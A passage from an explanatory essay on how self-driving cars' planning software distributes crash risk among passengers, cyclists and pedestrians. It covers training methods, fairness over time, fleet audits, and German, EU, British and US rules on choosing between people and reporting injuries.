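Minimising the collective cost, rather than the car's own risk, reduced every other road user's risk by 8.4% to 22.3% and increased the car's by 7.5% to 8.7%. The car lost hardly any time, travelling about 52 metres on average at T-junctions under either setting. Minimising only other people's risk worked badly, because it put the car in much more danger without consistently making others safer than the collective setting did.

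The planner also became more cautious when others couldn't easily predict the car's movements. In one merge, the car accelerated into a narrow gap when the other drivers had a good idea of what it would do, but waited for a larger gap when they didn't.

The percentages describe calculated risks rather than collisions. Tolksdorf and colleagues had to set the other drivers' uncertainty by hand because few models of it exist. The simulated drivers also never reacted to the car, whereas a surprised real driver might brake or swerve. The study therefore shows that the choice of viewpoint changes how a car drives and how its estimated risk is distributed, without showing how many injuries would be avoided.

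### Teaching software about rare dangers

Both of these planners compare paths with an explicit formula, whereas many newer systems learn from experience. Risk is hard to learn this way because it is close to zero nearly all the time. If training weights every moment equally, the system will learn mostly from moments with almost no risk.

Li and Okhrin (2025), in *Learning to Drive Ethically*, address this with prioritised replay. Their software stores past moments and returns more often to those where its predictions were furthest off. Each moment gets a priority

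$$p=\omega_r\lvert\delta_r\rvert+\omega_c\lvert\delta_c\rvert$$

where δ<sub>r</sub> is the error in predicting the reward for good driving and δ<sub>c</sub> is the error in predicting the risk cost. The weights ω shift during training. The software tries to earn as much reward as possible while keeping the total risk cost below a fixed limit. In its "ethical" mode, the cost combines Geisslinger's terms for total risk, equality and worst injury. In its "selfish" mode, it counts only risk to the car.

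Li and Okhrin trained their software in simulation on 1,300 traffic scenes recorded by Waymo's cars and tested it on 75 others. The table gives average risk scores under their strictest limit.

| Version | Risk to the car | Risk to others |
|---|---|---|
| No risk cost | 0.082 | 0.398 |
| Selfish, with replay | 0.041 | 0.099 |
| Ethical, with replay | 0.029 | 0.071 |
| Selfish, without replay | 0.044 | 0.154 |
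| Ethical, without replay | 0.049 | 0.165 |

Without replay, the ethical version was no better for other people than the selfish one. It had a fairer goal but too few useful examples to learn from. With replay, it was safer for both other people and the car, perhaps because avoiding trouble early helps everyone. Under the loosest limit, however, the selfish version was safer for the car. Scores also varied a lot between scenes, so the gap between 0.071 and 0.099 is only suggestive.

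In one test scene, the car followed a cyclist on a two-way road with heavy oncoming traffic. The version with no risk cost and the version without replay both tried to overtake with very little room. The full ethical version stayed behind the cyclist.

This partly answers the worry that moral principles are useless to software that learns. Engineers can't insert a rule about cyclists into a trained network by hand, but they can penalize risk to other people during training. They still have to choose the penalties. Li and Okhrin assumed that the car could perceive everyone reliably, so their results don't show what would happen to a child it failed to detect.

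### Fair at every moment, unfair over a year

All three planners consider only the people in the current scene. Nashed, Svegliato and Blodgett (2023), in *Fairness and Sequential Decision Making*, explain that the standard model of sequential decisions assumes that what happens next depends only on the present state and action. This is convenient for avoiding a collision, where what the car did last week doesn't matter. But the car can't take account of who bore past risks unless engineers add a record of those risks to the present state.

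Even if a planner gives the passenger and the cyclist the same small risk on every pass, their risks over a year can differ. A cyclist whom self-driving cars pass 5,000 times a year faces five times the annual risk of a commuter whose car passes 1,000 cyclists a year.

A maximum acceptable risk has the same weakness. If each of those 5,000 passes carried a risk just under a limit of 1 in 10 million, the cyclist's chance of serious injury would be about 1 in 2,000 a year. The planner would not detect this accumulated risk because the limit applies to each path separately.

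Software that never distinguishes between two people can still expose them to different risks, even if they cross the road equally often. In a hypothetical city, cars cause three near misses per 1,000 crossings at night and one per 1,000 by day, whoever is crossing. Hospital cleaners make 90% of their crossings at night, and office workers make 90% of theirs by day. Per 1,000 crossings, the cleaners have 2.8 near misses and the office workers have 1.2. Comparing the two groups only at night or only by day would not reveal this difference.

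Researchers can't easily fix this with methods they developed for one-off predictions. Some of those methods guarantee that a system chooses each option a minimum number of times. Nashed and colleagues say such guarantees are hard to extend to sequences of decisions, because each action changes the next situation. A car that slows down for a cyclist may reach the next crossing just as a pedestrian steps out.

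### Drawing lots

If cars chose at random, as Danaher suggests they could, the same group would at least not lose every time. This may also be more acceptable than it sounds. *Autonomous systems in ethical dilemmas* (Bodenschatz, Uhl and Walkowitz, 2021) tested attitudes to randomisation in three studies with 935 participants.

In the first, students earned an average of €8.70 each for a tedious task. One student in each group of four then had to cancel the pay of either one person or two others, or let a computer pick between these outcomes with equal probability. Using the computer would cancel the pay of 1.5 people on average. When the choice was hypothetical, 35% of 52 students left it to the computer and 56% chose to cancel one person's pay. When real money was at stake, 46% of 50 students left it to the computer and 48% cancelled one person's pay.

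Bodenschatz and colleagues asked 72 other people to rate how moral each choice was, and half of them gave the highest rating to letting the computer decide, so these students weren't simply avoiding responsibility. In the third study, many participants also preferred random choice in dilemmas about self-driving cars and scarce medical resources. But losing €8.70 is very different from losing a life, and the samples in the first study were small.

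Geisslinger considered randomness but rejected it, because a car might then not take the path its calculations favoured, which would be hard to justify after a crash. He also thought the equality term already distributed risk fairly. The first point is persuasive when one path is clearly better, but it has little force when two paths score almost the same. The second doesn't account for risks that a car can't divide. If the car must put either Amir or Bea at risk, a random draw gives them equal chances, which the equality term can't do.

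The car would have to draw once per encounter. If it drew again every time it planned a path, ten times a second, it might lurch from side to side. A fleet could spread risk more evenly by alternating between groups instead of drawing at random. If 1,000 choices each put the risk on one of two groups, a fair draw would typically leave each group's count about 16 above or below 500, whereas alternating would give exactly 500 each. But neither method helps people who face such choices more often than others.

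### Keeping a running total

A more direct remedy is to measure fairness over a history of decisions. *Temporal Fairness in Decision Making Problems* (Torres, Zehtabi and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of two lecturers who have taught 8.5 and 3.5 courses over four semesters. If they split the next three courses equally, that semester looks fair, but the gap between them stays at five courses. Giving all three to the second lecturer would reduce the gap to two, although that semester would look unfair on its own.

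Torres and colleagues score fairness as

$$F=1-\frac{\max_i S_i-\min_j S_j}{S}$$

where *S*<sub>i</sub> is the number of courses lecturer *i* has taught, including the new ones, and *S* is the total. An equal split scores 0.67 and the lopsided one scores 0.87. A scheduler that maximised this score would close the gap in two semesters, while one that always split the courses equally would never close it.

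They also allow old decisions to count for less. If each semester counts half as much as the one after it, equal splits bring the score to 0.99 within five semesters, but the first lecturer has still taught five extra courses. A company that used such a discount could report rapid progress without changing anything for the people who had borne the extra risk.

A company could keep similar totals of the risk its cars impose on cyclists, pedestrians and drivers on each stretch of road. The comparison with lecturers isn't exact, because somebody has to teach every course, while a car can often lower a cyclist's risk by slowing down, without shifting danger to anyone else. The company should therefore use the totals mainly to decide where its cars should be more careful, and not to justify driving closer to pedestrians because they were unusually safe last year.

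A separate program could also monitor the software's decisions and intervene when outcomes for different groups diverge too much. *Towards Responsible AI* (Cano Córdoba, 2025) develops "fairness shields" that override as few decisions as possible while keeping differences in outcomes between groups within a set limit over a fixed period. The thesis includes a counterexample in which one type of shield fails to keep decisions fair from period to period. Its fairness experiments used standard datasets rather than cars. Overriding a driving decision in the middle of a manoeuvre could cause a crash, so a shield would need to adjust general settings instead, such as speed on a particular street.

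### Auditing the fleet

Nashed and colleagues observe that researchers who study ethical decision-making usually check whether a system follows a set of rules, while those who study algorithmic fairness more often compare how frequently it fails different groups. The planners described here come from the first kind of research, so a company that uses one also needs to measure whether it shares risk fairly in practice.

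A fleet audit could start with the cars' own measurements of how closely they pass people. If passing distances typically vary by 40 cm, about 1,000 passes in each of two districts would usually be enough to detect a 5 cm difference in average distance. A real audit would need more, because passes on the same street are similar.

The auditor would have to decide what counts as a fair comparison. Cars may pass closer to people in a poor district because its streets are narrower. Comparing only streets of the same width would show whether the software treats similar situations alike, but it would hide that people in the poor district get less room. The auditor should report both that comparison and one across all streets.

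Auditors could also run two versions of the software through the same recorded scenes. Geisslinger found some scenarios in which two of his principles favoured paths that were more than 15 metres apart after two seconds. Those would be good scenes to start with, but an audit would also need thousands of ordinary ones to catch small differences that always favour the same people.

If a car passes a child it didn't detect, its log won't record the pass or the risk to the child. An audit that relies on the car's own records could therefore make the people it detects worst seem the safest. Auditors would need to check a sample of the raw video or use roadside cameras that don't depend on the car's software.

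### Correcting gaps without classifying people

Most of this requires no personal data. A car can detect that someone is on a bicycle and give them more room, and an audit can use the same information to compare cyclists with drivers. Differences in risk by race, age, sex or disability are harder to address. Geisslinger's planner deliberately uses none of these traits, and his thesis leaves the poorer detection of under-represented groups to the engineers who build the perception software. Excluding these traits keeps a planner from using them to favour a group, but also from detecting whether it is harming one.

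A car could directly correct such a gap in risk between groups only by classifying everyone it passed. The law limits the use of personal traits, and the car would often misclassify people. It would also build up a record of where members of each group had been.

One way round this is for researchers to compare passing distances with census data for each area afterwards, so the cars wouldn't need data on anyone's race. But area averages can understate a disparity or hide it completely. Suppose cars leave Black pedestrians 10 cm less room than white ones. If 80% of pedestrians are Black in one district and 20% in another, the average distances will differ by only 6 cm. If both districts are half Black, the averages will be the same.

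To find the remaining gap, researchers would need a smaller set of images labeled with people's traits, ideally from volunteers. They could test the software on these images before release and then delete the labels. The company could correct any gap they found by changing how its cars treat everyone, for example by making them drive more slowly wherever the detectors are less reliable.

Some features that are useful for driving are only loosely connected to personal traits. A car doesn't need to estimate a child's age to respond to a small figure near the kerb, or identify a disability to detect that somebody is crossing slowly. A map is more ambiguous, since a company could use the same one to make its cars drive more carefully in districts with missing crossings, or to pay less in damages by letting them take more risks in poor districts.

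## What do laws and official codes require?

The law partly determines whether a company may use its map to save on damages by shifting risk onto people in poor districts. Laws and official codes are clearest about the rarest case, a crash in which the car must endanger one person or another, and several forbid using age or sex to choose between them. They are vaguer about shifting risk in ordinary traffic. None of the main German, EU, British or US federal texts requires companies to report injuries in enough detail to compare victims by race, age or income.

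### Which texts are binding?

Germany has both an ethics code and a law for self-driving cars. Fourteen experts, including a former constitutional judge, a bishop and executives from Daimler and Volkswagen, wrote the code's twenty rules for the transport minister. The rules appear in the Ethics Commission's *Automated and Connected Driving* (2017) and are only advice. The law began as a federal government bill, the Bundesregierung's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und des Pflichtversicherungsgesetzes* (2021), and took effect in July 2021. It allows cars to operate without a driver in areas that the authorities have approved. But companies had not introduced such cars in significant numbers by May 2026, according to *Autonomes Fahren* (2026), by the German parliament's research service (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages).

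Bonnefon, Černy and colleagues (2020) made twenty recommendations to the European Commission in *Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles*. The group of fourteen included Danaher, who had formalised Liu's argument about structural discrimination. The recommendations aren't binding either, but the EU has had binding technical rules for approving fully automated vehicles since 2022. So far, manufacturers can get approval under these rules only for small series of up to 1,500 vehicles.

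Britain's Automated Vehicles Act, passed in May 2024, requires the transport secretary to write a statement of safety principles and to pay particular regard to it when deciding whether a car can drive itself safely. The statement is still a draft, published in the Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026). The consultation on it closed on 9 September, according to CMS's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* (2026). A summary of the Transport Committee's *Letter from the Minister for Roads and Buses, Department for Transport* (2026) gives late 2027 as the expected date for the full system of regulation.

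In the United States, the federal regulator NHTSA issued voluntary guidance in September 2016 that asked companies to explain how their cars dealt with ethical considerations. One example was a car stuck behind a double-parked vehicle on a road with a double yellow line, much like the case Suryana's experts discussed. NHTSA also wanted companies to be open about how they resolved conflicts between different people's safety, and to consult regulators, passengers and vulnerable road users. It dropped the request a year later, when it shortened the guidance, and described ethics as a subject for further research.

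### Choosing between people

The German code strictly prohibits any distinction by age, sex, or physical or mental constitution in an unavoidable crash, so a car could not use the age of the eight-year-old girl in Lin's example as a reason to spare her. The code also forbids offsetting victims against one another, but it allows that general programming to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable.

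These two positions seem to conflict. In 2006 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court struck down a power to shoot down hijacked airliners, because the state would be using innocent passengers as instruments for saving others. Christoph Lütge, a member of the commission, argues in TUM's *World’s first ethical guidelines for automated driving* that cars are different because the people on an airliner can be identified, whereas a programmer doesn't know who the victims will be. The commission compares such programming to compulsory vaccination, which is in everyone's interest but harms a few people who can't be identified beforehand.

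The commission accepts this argument only if the programming reduces the risk to every road user "in equal measure". In the earlier example of two groups of a million people, cars that put their occupants first saved 110 car users a year but only 30 walkers. A strict reading of the condition rules out that policy, along with nearly every other, since no software benefits everyone equally. Vaccines don't benefit everyone equally either, so the commission's comparison to them suggests a looser reading, which requires only that everyone be safer. But cars that put their occupants first would meet that requirement. The victims are also only partly unknown, because a company that can't name the next person its cars will hit may still know that its software makes that person more likely to be a cyclist.

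The commission couldn't agree on what a car should do when several people are already in immediate danger and it can't save them all. It thought saving as many as possible seemed reasonable, but recommended further study.

German law requires a crash-avoidance system that aims to prevent and reduce harm and gives human life the highest priority. If the car can't avoid endangering one life or another, the system must not give further weight to personal characteristics. The law doesn't specify whether the car should save the greater number. Kirchmair (2023), in *How to Regulate Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars*, refers to the law's "(non-)regulation" of moral dilemmas. The EU's 2022 approval rules similarly ban weighing personal characteristics.

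Bonnefon and colleagues treat a dilemma as the extreme case of distributing risk, which a car does all the time. They doubt that regulators can prescribe exactly what a car should do in every unavoidable crash. They would accept the car's behaviour in such a crash if it follows from a general way of distributing risk that aims at safer roads and more equality between kinds of road user. This avoids the need for a separate crash rule but makes the ordinary driving policy much more important.

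The British draft has no rule about choosing between people. Its first principle is that a car should obey traffic law, and its sixth is that a car should seek to minimise the potential for harm when risks occur. The draft doesn't specify which principle takes priority. The two conflict in the earlier crash with a bystander, where minimising harm meant mounting the pavement, which British traffic law forbids.

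### People outside the car

Under the German code, people who take part in creating the risks of traffic must not sacrifice people who don't. This resembles Hübner and White's limit on harming the uninvolved. But the commission also declines to require car users to give up their lives for others. It describes a car on a hillside road that comes upon several children playing and can either head towards them or go over the cliff. If the children are uninvolved, the car may not sacrifice them, yet its passenger has no duty to die for them. The code doesn't clearly explain how to reconcile these two rules.

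The EU's approval rules are more definite. A car's software may not rank the lives of people outside the car below those of its occupants, and it should take account of how vulnerable the people involved are when avoiding or softening a collision. This appears to prohibit a car that always puts its occupants first, at least in emergencies.

Under the German code, cars should pose as little risk as possible to vulnerable road users during ordinary driving. Bonnefon and colleagues want cars to adapt to these road users, rather than the other way around. Under the British draft, cars should be considerate around pedestrians, cyclists, motorcyclists, children, older adults and disabled people. These principles are too general for an engineer to work out how far a car should stay from a cyclist.

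Older traffic rules are more specific. German drivers must leave a cyclist at least 1.5 metres in towns and 2 metres elsewhere. Britain's Highway Code, which the draft tells self-driving cars to follow, recommends at least 1.5 metres at speeds up to 30 mph. In the earlier example of a car between a cyclist and another vehicle, a 1.5-metre minimum would rule out the position closest to the cyclist. But the company could still choose a gap of 1.5 or 1.9 metres, and the cyclist's risk would be four times as high at 1.5 metres.

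### Why banning age as an input isn't enough

A car can comply with a ban on weighing age and still endanger old people more than others. Suppose its software assumes that every pedestrian walks at 1.4 metres per second, and so needs five seconds to cross a seven-metre road. The car times itself to reach the crossing six seconds after a pedestrian steps off the kerb. By then, someone walking at the assumed speed has already crossed, but an 80-year-old woman walking at 0.8 metres per second still has 2.2 metres to go.

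The car will normally see her and brake, but later and harder than if it had expected her to be slow. Over many thousands of crossings, most close calls will involve slow walkers, who are more often old or disabled. The software never used anyone's age, and the German ban wouldn't apply anyway, because it covers only situations where the car can't avoid endangering a life.

The company could fix this by measuring each person's speed and giving slower walkers more time, without estimating anyone's age. A careless reading of the ban could discourage even that, since walking speed depends on physical constitution. Two respondents to an earlier British consultation pointed out that cars may need to behave differently around some people, such as children, to protect them. Equal treatment is a sensible rule for deciding whose life to save, but it can be harmful when people need different amounts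 of room or time.

### Effects on groups

The British draft comes closest to regulating effects that build up over many trips. Under its sixth principle, self-driving cars should improve road safety for all and avoid "any disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users".

This would cover a fleet that made the roads safer overall but more dangerous for cyclists. It might not cover one that made car users much safer and pedestrians only slightly safer, because nobody's risk would have increased. The draft doesn't define "disproportionate" either, so it is unclear whether a small increase in one group's risk would be acceptable in return for a large reduction elsewhere. It is also unclear which groups count. The Department for Transport had proposed a fairness principle about groups such as cyclists and pedestrians, and covering people in a poor neighbourhood, or Black pedestrians,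 may require a broader reading.

Bonnefon and colleagues recommend a clearer minimum: no category of road user should face more risk from self-driving cars than from conventional driving. But a category such as pedestrians is broad, so self-driving cars could meet this minimum by making pedestrians safer overall while putting those in one district in more danger than before.

Another British principle may affect software that learns by imitation. If developers use data from human drivers, those drivers should be representative, unimpaired, attentive and law-abiding. This would screen out people who illegally drive through a crossing while someone is on it, but not necessarily sober, attentive people who brake slightly later for Black pedestrians.

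Local authorities may also have some influence. German authorities approve each area in which the cars may operate. The London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026) discusses road danger and accessibility among the criteria for consenting to driverless passenger services. A city could in principle make its consent depend on safer crossings or regular comparisons between districts.

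| Text | Choosing between people | Risk to people outside the car | Effects on groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| German code, 2017 | No distinction by personal features | Cars must not sacrifice uninvolved people | General programming must lower everyone's risk equally |
| German law, 2021 | No weighting by personal characteristics | Ordinary traffic rules, such as passing distances | No specific rule |
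| EU expert group, 2020 | Behaviour should follow from a fair way of distributing risk | Cars should adapt to vulnerable people | No category of road user worse off than with human drivers |
| EU approval rules, 2022 | No weighting by personal characteristics | Lives outside must not rank below lives inside | No specific rule |
| British draft, 2026 | Minimise potential harm | Particular care around vulnerable people | No disproportionate increase in any group's risk |
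| US guidance, 2016 | Companies should explain their approach | Companies should consider effects on others | No specific rule |
| US guidance, 2017 | No specific rule | No rule on sharing risk | No specific rule |

### What companies have to report

A regulator can't enforce a rule about groups without knowing who gets hurt. The Bundesregierung's bill lists thirteen kinds of data that a car's keeper must store after crashes, near misses, unplanned swerves and other events. They include the car's position, speed, acceleration and software version, as well as the weather. The keeper must hand the data over when the authorities need it for their work. None of the thirteen kinds describes the people around the car or their injuries. Researchers could use the positions to check whether near misses cluster in poor districts, but they would need other data to find out who was involved.

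American companies have had to report crashes to NHTSA since 2021. A report shows whether the car hit, for example, a pedestrian or a cyclist, how serious the worst injury was and where the crash happened. It doesn't give the injured person's race, age or sex. NHTSA's separate records of fatal crashes contain such details, so researchers could try to match the two sets of records, but only for deaths.

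The British Act requires the transport secretary to publish a yearly report on how self-driving cars are performing, including how far their performance is consistent with the safety principles. If the sixth principle is kept, the report should therefore cover risk to groups. The government has the power to demand data from companies but has not decided what to collect.

The Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026) summarises 80 responses to its earlier call for evidence. Of the 59 respondents who answered a question about adding an equality and fairness principle, 85% supported it. Many respondents wanted figures on deaths and serious injuries for each kind of road user. Some also wanted to record victims' protected characteristics, the legal term for traits such as race, sex, age and disability. Others suggested comparing deployment in deprived and better-off areas, or using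 hospital records, which would avoid the need for cars to classify passers-by. The support for fairness is weak evidence of what the public or the people most at risk think, because only 15 of the 80 responses came from individuals and none came from a disability group.

A planned United Nations regulation on automated driving may add to these duties by requiring manufacturers to monitor and report on their cars in service. In June 2026 the Department for Transport expected it to come into force in early 2027, if adopted. One objection to the British fairness principle was that the UN rules already dealt with fairness, so another requirement would add complexity without making anyone safer. But monitoring overall safety won't reveal differences between groups unless someone records which group the victims belong to.

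### Binding rules or general safety targets?

The main argument for binding rules on risk distribution is that a fleet can meet a general safety target while making some people less safe. Suppose human drivers would kill 100 people over some distance, 20 of them pedestrians, and self-driving cars would kill 40 people over the same distance, 25 of them pedestrians. Total deaths fall by 60%, but pedestrian deaths rise by 25%. Market pressure won't necessarily correct this, because pedestrians aren't the company's customers. Berkey's worry about competition between companies also supports a binding rule.

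Supporters of general targets can reply that total deaths are much easier to measure. A fall from 100 to 40 is almost certainly not due to chance. But if the expected number of pedestrian deaths were still 20, chance alone would produce 25 or more about one time in six. A regulator acting on that figure might punish a company for bad luck. The Department for Transport rejected even an overall numerical target for now, because early deployments will be too small to show statistically whether a company has met it. Crash figures also arrive too late to help decide whether to authorise a car.

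The department also worries that going beyond international standards would delay authorisation and the safety benefits that come with it. In the example of the two groups, suppose that agreeing on a rule to share risk took a year, during which no self-driving cars could operate. Compared with immediately allowing cars that put their occupants first, 30 more walkers and 110 more car users would die that year. In each later year, the rule would save 35 walkers, but 40 more car users would die. By the end of the second year, fewer walkers would have died in total than without the rule, but the total for car users would keep getting worse. Whether the rule is worth having depends on how much priority walkers deserve, and a longer delay makes it harder to justify.

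These objections are stronger against a rule that requires equal outcomes than against rules about behaviour that regulators can test before a car goes on the road. The British draft already describes safe driving mainly in terms of behaviour. The industry body ITS UK supports the draft as a foundation for regulation in its *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles* (2026). The government could add a minimum distance at which a car must detect a child, or a minimum gap when passing a pedestrian, without waiting for thousands of injuries. Such rules wouldn't guarantee equal risk, because they don't change how often people encounter the cars.

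Regulators could require injury reports to state the kind of road user, the place and, where hospitals or police already know them, the injured person's age and sex. This would hardly delay anyone, and regulators could introduce it before they agree on what counts as a fair distribution. If they wait until the fleets are large, they will have no early records to compare with later ones.
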